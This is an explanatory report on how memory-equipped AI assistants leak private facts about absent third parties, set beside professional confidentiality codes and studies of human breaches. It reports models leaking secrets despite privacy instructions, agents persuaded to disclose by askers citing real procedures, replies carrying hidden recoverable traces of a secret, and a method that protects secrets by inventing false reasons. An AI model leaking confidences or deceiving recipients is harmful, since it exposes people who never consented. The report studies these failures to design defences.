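*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 562 simulated workplace chats. Each chat drew on a team of 20, and the assistant spoke for one member. Its memory contained something private about that person, such as a health condition, and its practical consequences, such as a need for a lighter schedule. The chat ended with a reasonable question about work. A good answer would mention the scheduling limit and leave out the illness.

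To isolate the effect of the group, the researchers ran the same material as a private exchange with the person who asked the question. Both versions included a note specifying who should not receive the information. GPT-5.5 leaked in 14.2% of the private exchanges and 26.7% of the group chats, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 9.9% and 23.5%. Six of the seven models leaked more in group chats. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, leaked in over 60% of cases in both settings.

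The researchers then asked the models simpler questions about 200 of the chats, such as who was present, who already knew the secret and whether the whole group should hear it. The Llama models often lost track of who was in the conversation. The strongest models more often answered every question correctly but leaked the secret anyway, or were wrong only about whether the whole group should hear it.

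The secrets in these chats concerned the assistant's own user. Ruzzetti and colleagues also note that families and friends may follow less explicit norms than coworkers do. A family chat could well be harder. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems that serve several users, found that models had much more trouble withholding improper facts when they looked relevant to the task than when they were plainly unrelated. Leo's drinking looks relevant to almost anything his family might plan, such as a birthday dinner or a lift home from the airport.

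### Long exchanges between agents

When two people's assistants arrange something directly, the people might not read every message. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) paired the ten CIMemories profiles with one another across 49 tasks, which gave 4,410 possible conversations. They used seven open-weight models as senders and measured the share of off-limits facts each sender revealed about its user over the whole conversation.

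The rates look low because each profile has so many facts. Qwen3-4B-Thinking leaked about 1.6% of the off-limits facts in a one-turn conversation and about 4.9% over six turns. If 100 of a user's 147 facts were off limits for a task, the second figure would mean about five private facts in one conversation. This model is also the source of the paper's headline claim that leakage rises up to threefold with length. Llama-3.1-8B rose by about 40% from a low base, and a larger Qwen model did not rise at all. (An appendix table prints the same rates ten times too large.)

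Most leaks happened early, with the rate per turn peaking in the first or second turn and then falling for almost every sender, so ending conversations sooner would help less than the threefold figure suggests. How much a model shared overall was the better predictor of leakage. Llama-3.1-8B leaked under 1% of the off-limits facts, but it shared only about a quarter of what its tasks required. Two small Qwen models shared about 40% of what was required and leaked about 4%. When Sharma and colleagues told the agents that completing the task was of the utmost importance, leakage rose by 39%, which fits the earlier evidence that readiness to use context is the main danger.

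The person asking can also be persuasive. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, simulated conversations in which one agent tried to get another to reveal private information about itself. In the baseline runs, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent holding the information always shared it with a rightful recipient, and never disclosed anything when there was no need and the asker had no relevant role. If the asker had a relevant role elsewhere, the holder still withheld the information in most conversations. It was more easily misled when a real procedure required the information but the wrong person asked, for example when a fellow student asked for bank details that the billing office needed for a refund. Someone asking Ana's assistant about Leo could likewise cite a real concern, such as who is driving the children, even if they shouldn't be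 given the answer.

### Facts pieced together across conversations

Ana might never tell the assistant that Leo attends a support group. In March she moves a dinner because he is busy on Tuesdays. In May she asks for directions to a church hall where she is picking him up, and in June she pastes in the hall's timetable, which lists a Tuesday meeting for people with drinking problems. No single conversation contains the secret, and Ana would have no reason to mark any of them as confidential.

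Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built 288 cases on this pattern, all about the user. The clues were in separate conversations, and a later task, such as writing to a landlord, did not require the secret. Six memory systems each stored the conversations and selected up to five records for the task, and the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote every reply. The researchers counted a case as a disclosure only if at least two of three replies linked the user to the right service, place and date.

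By that strict measure, the memory systems led to disclosure in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, even though the model had instructions not to volunteer unnecessary private facts. Giving it the complete conversations raised the rate to 22.9%. Part of the memory systems' advantage came from losing or failing to retrieve a clue, so a better memory would remove that protection.

Disclosure depended on the connections between records as well as their content. In 207 cases, the researchers replaced shared names and reference codes with unrelated labels but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with one memory system, MemGPT, and from 16.4% to 7.7% with another, A-Mem. A system that checks each memory separately for sensitive content would therefore miss much of the risk. It is unknown whether models would connect clues about a user's brother as readily. They would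 first have to recognize that the clues were about him and not Ana.

### Harmless replies that still carry a secret

A reply can contain traces of a secret that no human reader would notice. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a number to keep secret, then asked them for help with ordinary, unrelated tasks. The models refused every direct request for the number. Yet software trained on a model's replies recovered two-digit numbers perfectly from two models, and four-digit numbers 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that a model avoids the value it has to protect, and that this avoidance leaves a pattern.

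Facts about people were much harder to recover than numbers. In a test on CIMemories profiles, the trained observer detected 14% of the sensitive facts at a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, compared with 8.2% for a model that judged the text alone. These facts were again about the user. Leo's relatives are unlikely to train software on Ana's emails, so this kind of leak matters mainly if a company or a criminal collects many replies from the same assistant. Still, a transcript with no visible leak doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

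### Instructions and filters

The simplest remedy is an instruction to respect privacy. Ruzzetti and colleagues compared two versions in their group chats, this time without the note about who should be excluded. One was a strict general instruction, and the other, PrivacyChecker, made the model reason about privacy in explicit steps. They counted a reply as useful if it drew on at least one helpful, non-sensitive detail from memory. Each cell gives the percentage of replies that leaked, then the percentage that were useful.

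| Model | No instruction | Strict instruction | Step-by-step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.0 / 82.0 | 9.3 / 65.8 | 12.9 / 71.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1 / 74.9 | 9.2 / 65.8 | 17.9 / 73.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.5 / 81.1 | 51.4 / 77.4 | 31.1 / 74.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9 / 69.9 | 54.1 / 66.6 | 27.6 / 53.4 |

The step-by-step check looks like the better option for Gemini, which lost only about one point of usefulness with it. GPT-5.5 lost 10 points with the check and 16 with the strict instruction. The smaller models mostly didn't follow the strict instruction, which is unfortunate for people who run a small model on their own computer for privacy.

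Privacy instructions also had uneven effects in other tests. In the two-agent conversations, an instruction cut leakage by about 61% on average with no loss of task information, but the effect varied widely and was small for the Llama models. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, an instruction that warned about combining records had no clear effect with A-Mem. With MemGPT, it reduced disclosure from 11.1% to 5.9%, but refusals rose from 10.0% to 18.8%. The instruction in InferPriv lowered task completion by no more than 2.3 points, but recipients could still guess the attribute in 16% to 37% of cases.

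A longer instruction isn't always safer, either. The trained observer could not recover Claude Opus 4.6's digits better than chance when the model had a short instruction to protect the secret number, but it got 64% of them right when the model had a long, detailed policy. Fairoze and colleagues found that the effect depends on naming a particular value to protect. A general instruction to be discreet may leave fewer traces than a list of Leo's secrets headed "never mention".

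An assistant that withholds a private fact also has to decide what to say instead. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of drafting a reply: omitting the fact, describing it vaguely and inventing a different reason. They rewrote the PrivacyLens cases about other people so that every secret was the user's. After two rounds of follow-up questions, the share of secrets that an observer could identify exactly had risen by 11.8 percentage points for vague replies, 8.3 for omissions and 3.9 for invented reasons.

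Xiao and colleagues favour the invented reason because it kept 98.5% of the usefulness of an unprotected reply, compared with 86.6% for omission. In their results, though, omission gave away the least after the follow-up questions. An invented reason also deceives the recipient. If Ana's assistant told her mother that Leo had the flu, it would protect his secret by spreading a false claim about his health.

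Filters can be more effective than instructions, but crude ones reduce the number of tasks the assistant completes. Masking personal details in memory eliminated the pieced-together disclosures with A-Mem but cut task completion from 20.2% to 5.2%. Giving the model only one retrieved record also eliminated them, and completion fell to 13.2%. A separate model that edited finished replies cut disclosure to zero with A-Mem and 0.3% with MemGPT, and completion rose, mainly on tasks whose scoring rewarded leaving out unrelated personal details. But this filter was told what each task permitted, which a real assistant would have to work out for itself.

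Training may also reduce leaks. The method in *It Takes Two* kept the small Qwen model's accumulated violations on CIMemories below 5%, compared with about 26% before training. This is promising for facts about users, but the result comes from only one model.

### Limits on what the assistant says from memory

Memory can lead a user to reveal more, even when the assistant does not intend to ask. Kaneko and colleagues simulated long-term use and found that consulting memory improved replies but also increased exposure. They traced users' further disclosures to a loop. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts, and the assistant records it. When the assistant later takes shift work for granted, the user confirms it and adds a detail, which the assistant also records.

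The simulations followed 300 invented users through 80 sessions with each of four models. With memory, 38.1% of replies carried forward something from an earlier session, and users gave a specific personal detail in 18.5% of their later turns, compared with 12.1% without memory. Their opening messages hardly differed, which suggests that the assistant's replies caused the increase. All eight people in a pilot also revealed more with memory on.

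Users could not easily escape this loop of guesses. If they corrected a wrong assumption, they disclosed the right answer. If they refused to discuss a topic, the assistant's later guesses shifted towards the more sensitive possibility, such as having no health insurance. If they left a mistake uncorrected, it tended to become a settled part of the record.

All the measured attributes described the user or the user's household, but the loop could also work on a confidence. Suppose the assistant remembers that Leo had stopped drinking, but he has since relapsed. It tells Ana that he will be a reliable driver for the wedding "now that he's sober". Ana can correct it, which discloses the relapse, or let it pass, which leaves a false and possibly dangerous belief in the record, but Leo can do neither.

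Kaneko and colleagues found that the best place to interrupt the loop was the assistant's reply, using their instruction not to state or presuppose personal attributes. Filtering or anonymizing what users said, or what the assistant stored, lost much of the benefit of memory. For Ana, the instruction would probably mean the small inconvenience of having to mention Leo's drinking again when she wants advice about it. But the instruction only slows the growth of the record. It doesn't remove anything Ana has already said or settle who else may use the record.

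### Memory that records who was present

A different approach takes the decision away from the model. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes that every stored fact carry a label listing the people present when the assistant learned it. Before each reply, the system checks who is in the current conversation and gives the model only the facts whose labels include all of them. In symbols, a fact m may enter a conversation C only if

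V(C) ⊆ Aud(m)

where V(C) is the set of people in the conversation now and Aud(m) is the fact's audience, the people on its label. The assistant's owner is in every audience. If the system can't tell who is present, it uses only public facts.

Suppose Ana's assistant has stored three facts. Ana told it privately that Leo is drinking, so that fact's label contains only her. Leo mentioned in a chat with Ana and the assistant that he has a counsellor, so that label contains Ana and Leo. The restaurant for Leo's birthday came up in a family chat, so its label contains all three people.

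| Who is in the chat | Leo is drinking {Ana} | Leo has a counsellor {Ana, Leo} | The restaurant {Ana, Leo, mother} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Available | Available | Available |
| Ana and her mother | Withheld | Withheld | Available |
| Ana and Leo | Withheld | Available | Available |
| Ana and someone unidentified | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

Now Ana's mother joins a chat with Ana and the assistant and asks whether there is anything they should know before the birthday. The label on Leo's drinking lists Ana but not her mother, so the system leaves the fact out before the model starts to write. The model can still name the restaurant, but it cannot hint at the drinking by asking for alcohol-free drinks, or leave a hidden trace of it, because it never received the fact. The rule ignores whom a fact is about, so it protects Leo as it would protect Ana.

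Liu found no forbidden facts in 79 invented scenarios, a result the rule guarantees if the software applies it correctly. The fuller version, Liu's *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), also covers summaries. A summary that can't be divided is available only to people allowed to see all its sources, so a note combining Leo's drinking with the restaurant would be for Ana alone. In a test with 10,000 simulated histories, no forbidden fact entered any of 200,000 contexts, while ordinary memory search exposed a forbidden fact in 82% of its contexts. The labelled system also retrieved more of the facts that people were entitled to see, because facts about others no longer competed for space. However, the histories were synthetic, the work comes from one independent researcher, and the guarantee fails if the system misidentifies someone in the chat.

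The drawback is excessive secrecy. Leo may have told his mother himself, but the label doesn't record that, so the assistant won't mention the fact in front of her until Ana expressly allows it. Liu accepts this because guessing who already knows would bring back the risk of leaks.

The rule also fails to prevent several leaks. If Ana asks the assistant to draft an email to her mother while no one else is there, only Ana counts as present, so every fact is available for the draft. A system could close this gap by counting the recipient as present. It would be harder to account for people who are in the room but not in the chat, such as a friend who hears a speaker in Ana's kitchen answer a question about the weekend.

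The label also records who heard Ana, but the system has no way to record that Leo asked her to tell no one. If Ana tells the assistant about Leo's drinking while her friend Priya is in the chat, the system adds Priya to the label, and the assistant may raise the subject whenever she and Ana are both there.

A correctly labeled fact may still not be worth bringing up. Suppose Leo eventually tells Ana and their mother about the relapse in the family chat. The assistant is then allowed to mention it to all three of them, even while they are choosing a cake. Liu leaves tact out of the rule. An instruction not to raise personal matters from memory could prevent that reminder, if the model follows it.

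## What do professional codes say about people a client talks about?

Suppose Ana takes her worry about Leo to a counsellor instead of an assistant. The counsellor also has to decide what to record, whom to tell and when to bring Leo up, but must follow a written code of ethics. Such codes protect Leo a good deal, but mostly because Ana is a client, and she can waive much of that protection.

### The current editions

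Social workers in the United States follow the rules in *Social Workers' Ethical Responsibilities to Clients*, part of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW) code of ethics. NASW (2021) describes an update that dealt mainly with cultural competence and self-care. NASW's *Ethical Standard of the Month* explains that an earlier revision, which mostly concerned technology and added five standards, changed the confidentiality rules more.

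The American Psychological Association is partway through replacing the edition of its code that took effect in 2017. Psychologists could comment on a draft until March 2025, and *Ethics Committee Presents*, the association's programme for its August 2026 convention, still listed a discussion of the "current draft".

The American Counseling Association has gone through the same process more quickly. After collecting comments on a draft, it promised a final version for the fall (ACA, 2026). *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (National Board for Certified Counselors, 2026) reports that the association's governing board is due to consider that version at its fall meeting. Separate guidelines, which the association can change more easily, will cover AI and record keeping. Until the board adopts the new code, the 2014 code still applies to counsellors (ACA, 2014).

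### What the codes share

Before Ana says much, the professional has to explain when what she says might be disclosed. Social workers should explain as early as possible, and again when necessary, when someone might request her information and when the law might force its release. Psychologists must also tell her how they expect to use the information, and those who work online must explain the risks to privacy. The ACA's draft requires counsellors to explain the limits both aloud and in writing, with subpoenas as an example, and to tell clients if they use AI for their records. An assistant's terms of service include some of the same information, but Ana usually accepts them long before she mentions Leo.

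When a social worker discloses something, NASW allows only "the least amount of confidential information necessary", and only what bears directly on the purpose. The counsellors' draft limits disclosure to essential information, and psychologists may put only relevant information in their reports. So if Ana asks for a letter supporting her request for time off, the letter can confirm that she needs leave for a family matter, but it shouldn't mention drinking. In the CIMemories tests, models must make much the same judgement when they write to landlords and employers.

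A related rule restricts what professionals ask. Social workers should not seek private information from or about clients without compelling professional reasons, and ACA's draft permits such requests only when they benefit the counselling. A counsellor can ask Ana whether she feels safe around Leo, but shouldn't ask about his marriage out of mere curiosity. By this standard, an assistant that ended every reply with another sympathetic question about Leo would be at fault even if it never repeated the answers.

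Disclosure usually requires the client's consent. Even when the law or a danger to someone overrides Ana's wishes, a social worker should tell her first if possible and explain the likely consequences. The counsellors' draft would also involve her in the decision. If a court demands her information without her consent and the disclosure could harm her, a social worker should ask the court to withdraw the order, narrow it or keep the records under seal.

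Professionals also need advice and training, which means talking about clients to people who have never met them. Social workers may not identify a client in teaching without consent. When they consult someone about a case, they need either consent or a compelling reason to identify the client. Psychologists who consult colleagues must leave out anything that could reasonably lead to the client's identification, unless the client has agreed or they can't avoid disclosing it. This broader test, which the counsellors' draft shares, covers combinations of details that are harmless on their own, such as a church hall, a weekday and a first name, which a ban on surnames would miss. Psychologists may use a case in lectures and publications if they take reasonable steps to disguise the person or have the person's written consent.

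### Whom the rules protect

These rules would clearly protect a secret about Ana herself. Leo's position depends on how each rule describes the people it covers.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Leo, if only Ana is a client |
|---|---|---|
| Social workers keep information confidential | Anyone, if the information came up in professional work | Protected |
| Social workers may disclose with consent | The client, who gives the consent | Ana decides |
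| Psychologists, and counsellors under the draft, hide identities when consulting colleagues | Clients and others who have a confidential relationship with the professional | Not mentioned |
| Social workers take care when showing clients their records | Other people whom the records identify or discuss | Protected |
| Counsellors, under the draft, show each client only their own part of a shared record | Other clients | Not mentioned |

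Social workers must protect all the information they obtain in the course of their work, not only information about the client. This includes Leo's relapse, no matter who told them about it. However, Ana can release the social worker from that duty without Leo having any say.

Suppose Leo's wife is seeking custody of the children, and Ana, who sides with the wife, asks her own social worker for a written statement about the relapse. Ana's consent is valid, and the social worker does not need Leo's. Consent only permits a disclosure, so the social worker can still refuse. But Leo would be relying on a stranger's judgement, because he has no right of his own to prevent the disclosure.

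The rules on disguise have the same weakness. Leo has no confidential relationship with Ana's psychologist, so the psychologist's duty to hide identities from colleagues does not cover him. In practice, a good disguise for Ana has to disguise Leo too, because anyone who recognizes him will soon recognize her. But Leo loses this indirect protection if Ana agrees to be named in a published case, since everyone who knows her could then work out who her brother is.

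So the claim that an absent relative is protected only through the client's confidentiality is mostly right, but there is a good argument for this arrangement. If Ana's counsellor needed Leo's permission to discuss him, asking for it would reveal that Ana was in counselling and had broken her promise. Someone with a violent partner could hardly get help under such a rule. The counsellor's silence towards everyone else also protects Leo's secret about as well as a promise to him would, at least until Ana wants the information shared.

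The codes don't cover the condition Leo set, which Ana broke by telling the counsellor. The counsellor's duties start from what Ana and the counsellor agree. In the terms of contextual integrity, the code supplies a new transmission principle for the flow from Ana to the counsellor, but doesn't cover the one attached to the flow from Leo to Ana. A counsellor might well ask Ana what Leo expected, but out of good sense rather than because the code requires it.

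### Rules that protect the relative directly

Some rules do protect Leo whatever Ana wants. NASW tells social workers who give a client access to a record to protect the confidentiality of other people who appear in it. Ana already knows what she said about Leo, so this rule matters more when someone else supplied the information. If Leo's wife had phoned the social worker with an account of the relapse, Ana's right to see her own file would not automatically include the details of that call.

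Data-protection law has similar provisions for records about two people. Under European law, one person's right to a copy of their data must not harm the rights of others. American health privacy rules let a provider withhold information that came from a relative or friend under a promise of confidentiality, if showing it to the patient would probably reveal who supplied it. A provider may also refuse access when the record refers to another person and a licensed professional judges that letting the patient see it would probably cause that person substantial harm.

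These provisions can also work against Leo. If he asked an AI company in Europe for all the data it held about him, a full answer could reveal that Ana had been discussing him. The company would have to weigh his right to know against her privacy, so he might learn less than if he had created the record himself.

Limits on notes reduce what there is to disclose. Under ACA's draft, counsellors keep the records necessary for their services. On a sensible reading, Ana's counsellor should record that she is worried about her brother's drinking but leave out his employer and the location of his support group, unless those details affect her care. An assistant could apply the same test before adding something to persistent memory.

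Psychologists have another rule that helps absent people, though it concerns accuracy more than secrecy. In general, they may give an opinion about someone's psychological characteristics only after examining that person. If an examination isn't practical despite reasonable efforts, they must document those efforts and explain how the lack of an examination limits their conclusions. Some work, such as reviewing records, doesn't require an examination, but they must still explain the basis for their conclusions. A psychologist who has heard only Ana's side should therefore not tell her that Leo is a narcissist. The rule would be useful for warmth-trained assistants, given how readily the warm models in the experiments accepted users' false beliefs.

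Professional codes also rule out idle talk about confidential information, whoever it concerns. Psychologists may discuss such information only for scientific or professional purposes, and only with people clearly concerned with the matter. Social workers should not discuss it in hallways, waiting rooms, lifts or restaurants.

Ana could also take her worry to Leo's doctor. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, tells them not to refuse to listen to a patient's relatives on grounds of confidentiality, because listening discloses nothing. It also tells them to be careful not to confirm a relative's suspicions by accident, and to warn the relative that the doctor may have to tell the patient what they said. Leo, the person being discussed, has the stronger claim here because he is the patient. An assistant that listens to Ana has no comparable duty to Leo, because he isn't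 its user.

### Secrets between clients in couple and family therapy

In couple and family therapy, the person a client talks about is often a client too. Suppose Leo and his wife see a counsellor together, and Leo phones between sessions to say he has started drinking again and his wife doesn't know. The counsellor owes Leo confidentiality but also has a duty to give his wife honest help with their marriage.

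The codes deal with this mainly by requiring professionals to clarify the arrangements beforehand. Social workers, psychologists and, under the draft, counsellors must make clear at the start which people are clients and what relationship the professional will have with each person. Social workers should also seek agreement on each person's right to confidentiality, their duty to protect what the others say, and whether participants may share information electronically or outside the sessions. They must also say that they can't guarantee everyone will honour it. They should explain their own policy, and their employer's, on passing information from one participant to another.

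No code prescribes what that policy should be. The psychologists' draft would add a duty to make reasonable efforts to protect the confidentiality of all parties, but that does not settle what to do about Leo's phone call. Under ACA's draft, counsellors should seek a written agreement, and the people in the relationship are treated as the client unless there is an agreement to the contrary. That suggests Leo's wife has some claim to what the counsellor knows about the marriage. But under the rule on records, she may see only the parts that relate directly to her, without confidential information about any other client, so she would have no right to read the note about Leo's call.

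A therapist can choose to keep each partner's secrets because people say things alone that they would never say in front of a partner. A woman who is afraid of her husband can say so safely, and Leo can admit to drinking before he is ready to tell his wife. But the counsellor then has to keep working with Leo's wife as if the call had never happened. If she says in the next session that she trusts Leo with the children because he is sober, the counsellor can't correct her. Even starting to ask about alcohol might give the secret away, just as a model can reveal a diagnosis through the arrangements it requests. If she later finds out about the drinking, she will also learn that the counsellor knew.

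Under a no-secrets policy, the counsellor tells couples in advance that anything one partner says privately may be discussed with both. Leo then knows the terms before he phones, and the counsellor never has to deceive his wife. The counsellor can give Leo until the next session to tell her himself, so many disclosures can still come from the person concerned. But Leo may not phone at all, and then the couple spends months discussing money or housework while the counsellor knows nothing about the drinking. The policy could also endanger a wife who says privately that she plans to leave a violent husband, if the counsellor tells him.

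The wording of a no-secrets policy matters. "I may share what you tell me" leaves the counsellor a choice, whereas "I will not keep secrets" sounds like a commitment to reveal everything. A counsellor who says the second and then keeps quiet about a trivial old flirtation has broken a promise, though it was probably unwise to make it. A written agreement also gives the counsellor the consent needed to pass something on, which a remark halfway through therapy might not.

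Other therapists decide case by case. This lets them treat an affair that ended ten years ago differently from a relapse that affects who drives the children to school. They can also consider whether telling the partner would help, and whether the client who confided the secret is likely to tell them soon anyway. But neither client can predict what the therapist will do. Leo may assume that the counsellor will protect him while his wife assumes that the counsellor would tell her anything important, though both agreed to the same vague policy. A therapist who is uncomfortable with conflict may also find reasons to stay silent every time.

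For most couples, a no-secrets policy with a stated exception for safety seems best, because the counsellor doesn't have to mislead one partner or surprise the other. The exception does leave some decisions to the counsellor's judgment. If one partner may be afraid of the other, the case for confidential individual conversations is stronger, and joint therapy may be the wrong setting.

Liu's proposed labelled memory is in effect a strict policy of keeping individual secrets. Software can follow it better than a counsellor can, because the model never receives the fact, while a counsellor has to pretend not to know it. But the model can still do harm through ignorance. If Leo's wife and Ana together ask it to plan lifts for the children, it may assign Leo to drive, although Ana has told it privately why he shouldn't. A counsellor who knew the secret could at least suggest another driver.

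### Which rules depend on a professional

An assistant lacks several things that make these rules work among people, including a licence. When a social worker has to decide whether a reason for asking or disclosing is "compelling", the code relies on a trained person who could lose the right to practise for abusing that judgement. The American rule that lets a provider withhold a record to prevent harm to someone else also requires a licensed professional to make the assessment. An AI company could copy the wording into a model's instructions, but a licensed person would still not be making the judgement.

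A counselling client also has a single person accountable for her secret. Ana's counsellor hears it, remembers the terms on which she shared it and answers for what happens to it. Under ACA's draft, that responsibility extends to employees, students, clerical assistants and volunteers who might see her information, and the counsellor must appoint someone to take charge of the records if the counsellor dies or becomes incapacitated. With an assistant, Ana may tell one model about Leo, a later version may retrieve the memory, and an employee who has spoken to neither of them may review the chat. The company can accept legal responsibility for all of this, but the model that tells Ana her secret is safe can't control what the later version or the employee does with it.

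Conversations with an assistant also lack legal privilege. In 1996 the US Supreme Court recognized a privilege in federal courts for what patients tell their psychotherapists, including licensed social workers who provide therapy. A professional who asks a court to withdraw an order for Ana's records can therefore often cite an established privilege. A company can ask a court to narrow a demand for chat logs, but it has much weaker grounds without a recognized privilege. Calling an assistant a counsellor, or training it to sound like one, does not make the chats privileged, and may lead Ana to say more about Leo than she would if she knew they weren't.

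The codes also separate professional relationships from personal ones. NASW tells social workers to avoid contacting clients online for personal purposes, and ACA's draft prohibits a "personal virtual relationship" with a current client. Counsellors can be as kind as they like, but clients should not come to regard them as friends. Companion apps sell a personal virtual relationship, and some people also use them for the kind of help a counsellor gives. These users may expect both a friend's loyalty and a counsellor's confidentiality, although the app's maker has promised neither.

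Several of the rules don't depend on a licence or a court, so an assistant can follow them. It can avoid unnecessary questions about Leo, keep fewer details about him, include only what a task requires in a message, and check with Ana before sending anything that concerns him. Explaining the limits of confidentiality truthfully at the outset is harder, because the assistant needs accurate information about what its company stores, who may read it and when the company would report something to the police. The company may also change any of these practices after Ana has spoken.

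## How do human helpers break confidences in practice?

A counsellor can know the professional code well and still mention a client to a friend. Few such breaches are discovered, because the person discussed is usually absent and can't complain about a conversation they never hear of. Complaints and disciplinary cases can therefore capture only a small share of breaches. Better evidence comes from researchers who listened to hospital staff talking or surveyed professionals anonymously about what they had done.

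### Talk that others overhear

*Elevator talk* (Ubel, Zell and colleagues, 1995) reports what four observers heard in the lifts of five hospitals. On 259 trips that gave staff a chance to talk, the observers heard 39 inappropriate comments. Eighteen of these broke a patient's confidentiality, and the rest included insults about patients and remarks that cast doubt on the quality of care. Breaches therefore occurred on at most 7% of trips. The 14% that later writers sometimes quote covers inappropriate comments of every kind.

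Beltran-Aroca, Girela-Lopez and colleagues (2016) make this mistake in *Confidentiality breaches in clinical practice*, but they have much more data of their own. They trained 99 medical students to record breaches during placements at a large Spanish hospital. The students agreed to keep the study secret so that staff wouldn't change their behaviour. In 33,157 hours they recorded 520 breaches, or about one every 64 hours.

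Of these breaches, 54.6% involved sharing or looking up patient information without good reason, such as discussing a patient with a colleague who had no part in the treatment. Another 34.4% involved careless handling of records, such as leaving a folder open on a counter. The remaining 11% came from poor facilities or organization, as when a surgeon had nowhere but a corridor to speak to a family. Public areas, including corridors, lifts and the cafeteria, accounted for 38% of all breaches.

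Each student saw only a small part of a hospital with nearly 1,200 beds, so breaches across the whole hospital were probably more frequent than one in 64 hours. The rate also depends heavily on what observers count and where they stand. Beltran-Aroca and colleagues cite an earlier study of an emergency department that found between 3 and 24 breaches an hour in treatment areas. Its observers chose places where breaches were likely and counted a wide range of things they could see or overhear. The Spanish results are a better guide to the kinds of breach than to their frequency. Doctors made up half of the staff involved, but that may only reflect whom the students followed.

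Some of these breaches happen because even discreet staff lack a private place to talk. In one emergency department, 36% of patients and relatives overheard staff conversations. After the department got rid of rooms divided only by curtains, the share of patients who overheard anything fell to 14%. *Health professionals' knowledge and attitude towards patient confidentiality and associated factors* (2022) surveyed 410 professionals in a setting with few resources, and 56.5% agreed that they discuss a patient's condition with the patient in front of others. Many of them may have had no private room to use.

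### Talk with friends

The best-known survey of what therapists do with confidences is *Ethics of Practice* (Pope, Tabachnick and Keith-Spiegel, 1987). Its questionnaire went to 1,000 American psychologists who practised psychotherapy, and 456 replied. They reported how often they had engaged in each of 83 behaviours and whether they thought it ethical. Three of the behaviours involved indiscreet talk about clients.

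| Behaviour | Had done it, at least rarely | Thought it unquestionably unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing clients with friends, without names | 76.4% | 32.9% |
| Disclosing confidential data unintentionally | 61.9% | 75.2% |
| Discussing a client with friends, by name | 8.1% | 94.5% |

The psychologists' conduct was at least as strict as their stated beliefs for 79 of the 83 behaviours, but these three were among the four exceptions. So the respondents mostly knew that they shouldn't let confidential information slip, and most had done it anyway. *Dangers and Benefits of Social Media on E-Professionalism of Health Care Professionals* (2021) describes a study that found a similar gap among nursing students. All of them knew that posting a patient's name or picture was a breach, yet 34% knew of fellow students who had breached confidentiality on Facebook. The share of students who did so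 could be lower, since a whole class can see one bad post.

The figures for psychologists should also be read with care. Nearly everyone who admitted an unintended disclosure said it happened "rarely", and the question covered a whole career. But people can report only the slips they noticed, and more than half of those who received the questionnaire didn't return it. The survey also asked about friends but not spouses, who probably hear the most about a bad day at work.

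Helpers who talk about clients with friends usually excuse it by saying they left out the name. This is often a good excuse, but it is a poor one in a small town, where a friend may recognize the client from a detail or two.

### Snooping and over-full replies

Snooping means opening someone's record out of personal interest, with no professional need. The students in the Spanish hospital saw staff look up the electronic records of acquaintances who weren't their patients and hadn't agreed to it. Beltran-Aroca and colleagues say deliberate breaches like this were rare. But a nurse reading a neighbour's file looks like a nurse at work, so an observer would miss most cases. A log of who opened which record is a much better way to find them. The students also found unattended computers that anyone could have used, which makes snooping easy for visitors as well as staff.

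Helpers also break confidences by giving more information than a legitimate request calls for. Suppose Leo's employer asks his doctor to confirm the dates of his sick leave, and the doctor sends a letter explaining that Leo was in treatment for alcohol. The employer was entitled only to the dates. The same thing happens when a lawyer requests one report and receives the whole file.

*Keeping medical information safe and confidential* (2024) reports that a literature review found one of patients' main concerns was doctors sharing information with family members and others, although patients mostly agreed to let their families know. This doesn't measure how often doctors say too much, and counts are hard to find, but there are good reasons to expect that they often do. Sending everything takes less time than deciding what to leave out, and nobody can then accuse the sender of hiding something.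 A professional who answers too fully may also feel that they have been helpful, which makes the mistake hard to notice and correct.

### Why friends and relatives tell

Leo confided in his sister Ana, who had no code to follow. The most detailed evidence on how often people like Ana tell someone else comes from Salerno and Slepian (2022), in *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People’s Secrets*. They gave 152 people a list of 20 common kinds of secret, then asked which of these someone had confided in them and whether they had revealed it to anyone. The participants had heard 1,843 secrets and revealed 475, or 26%. A second group, whose total also included secrets learned by accident or from somebody else, revealed 30% of 2,064.

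Salerno and Slepian argue that people often reveal a secret to punish an act that offends their own morals. Their experiments, which used hypothetical scenarios, support this fairly well. In one, participants imagined that a friend had told them a secret and asked them to tell no one. If the secret was something the participant would consider morally wrong, 34% said they would tell at least one person, compared with 14% if it was not. In another, participants read about the same acts, such as theft or infidelity, either as secrets or as things the person didn't mind others knowing. When the act was secret, participants who thought exposure would be a fitting punishment were more likely to tell. When it was not secret, their willingness to tell depended on how interesting and gossip-worthy they found it.

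The evidence from real secrets is weaker. Among secrets learned by any means, each extra point of immorality on a ten-point scale raised the odds of telling by 9%. Among secrets confided directly, immoral ones were no more likely to be told than others. Salerno and Slepian's explanation is that outrage pushes people to tell, but the seriousness of the matter also makes them want to protect the person who trusted them, and the two effects cancel out. They replicated the pattern in a further, preregistered study.

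Their own breakdown suggests that punishment explains only part of the telling. Confidants revealed 30% of the sexual infidelities they had heard about, an act they rated 8.6 out of 10 for immorality. They revealed 31% of confessions that somebody was unhappy at work, which they rated 1.9. They also revealed 30% of secrets about self-harm, where getting help seems a much likelier motive than revenge. Mental health problems came out 18% of the time, and addictions that didn't involve drugs only 13%. (That last figure comes from just 60 secrets.)

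The 26% is a rough guide to how often people tell anybody at all, because the question didn't separate telling a therapist from telling the whole office. Salerno and Slepian also didn't ask participants why they told. They inferred the motive from each participant's general views about whether exposure is an acceptable punishment, but someone who had exposed a friend may have adopted those views afterwards.

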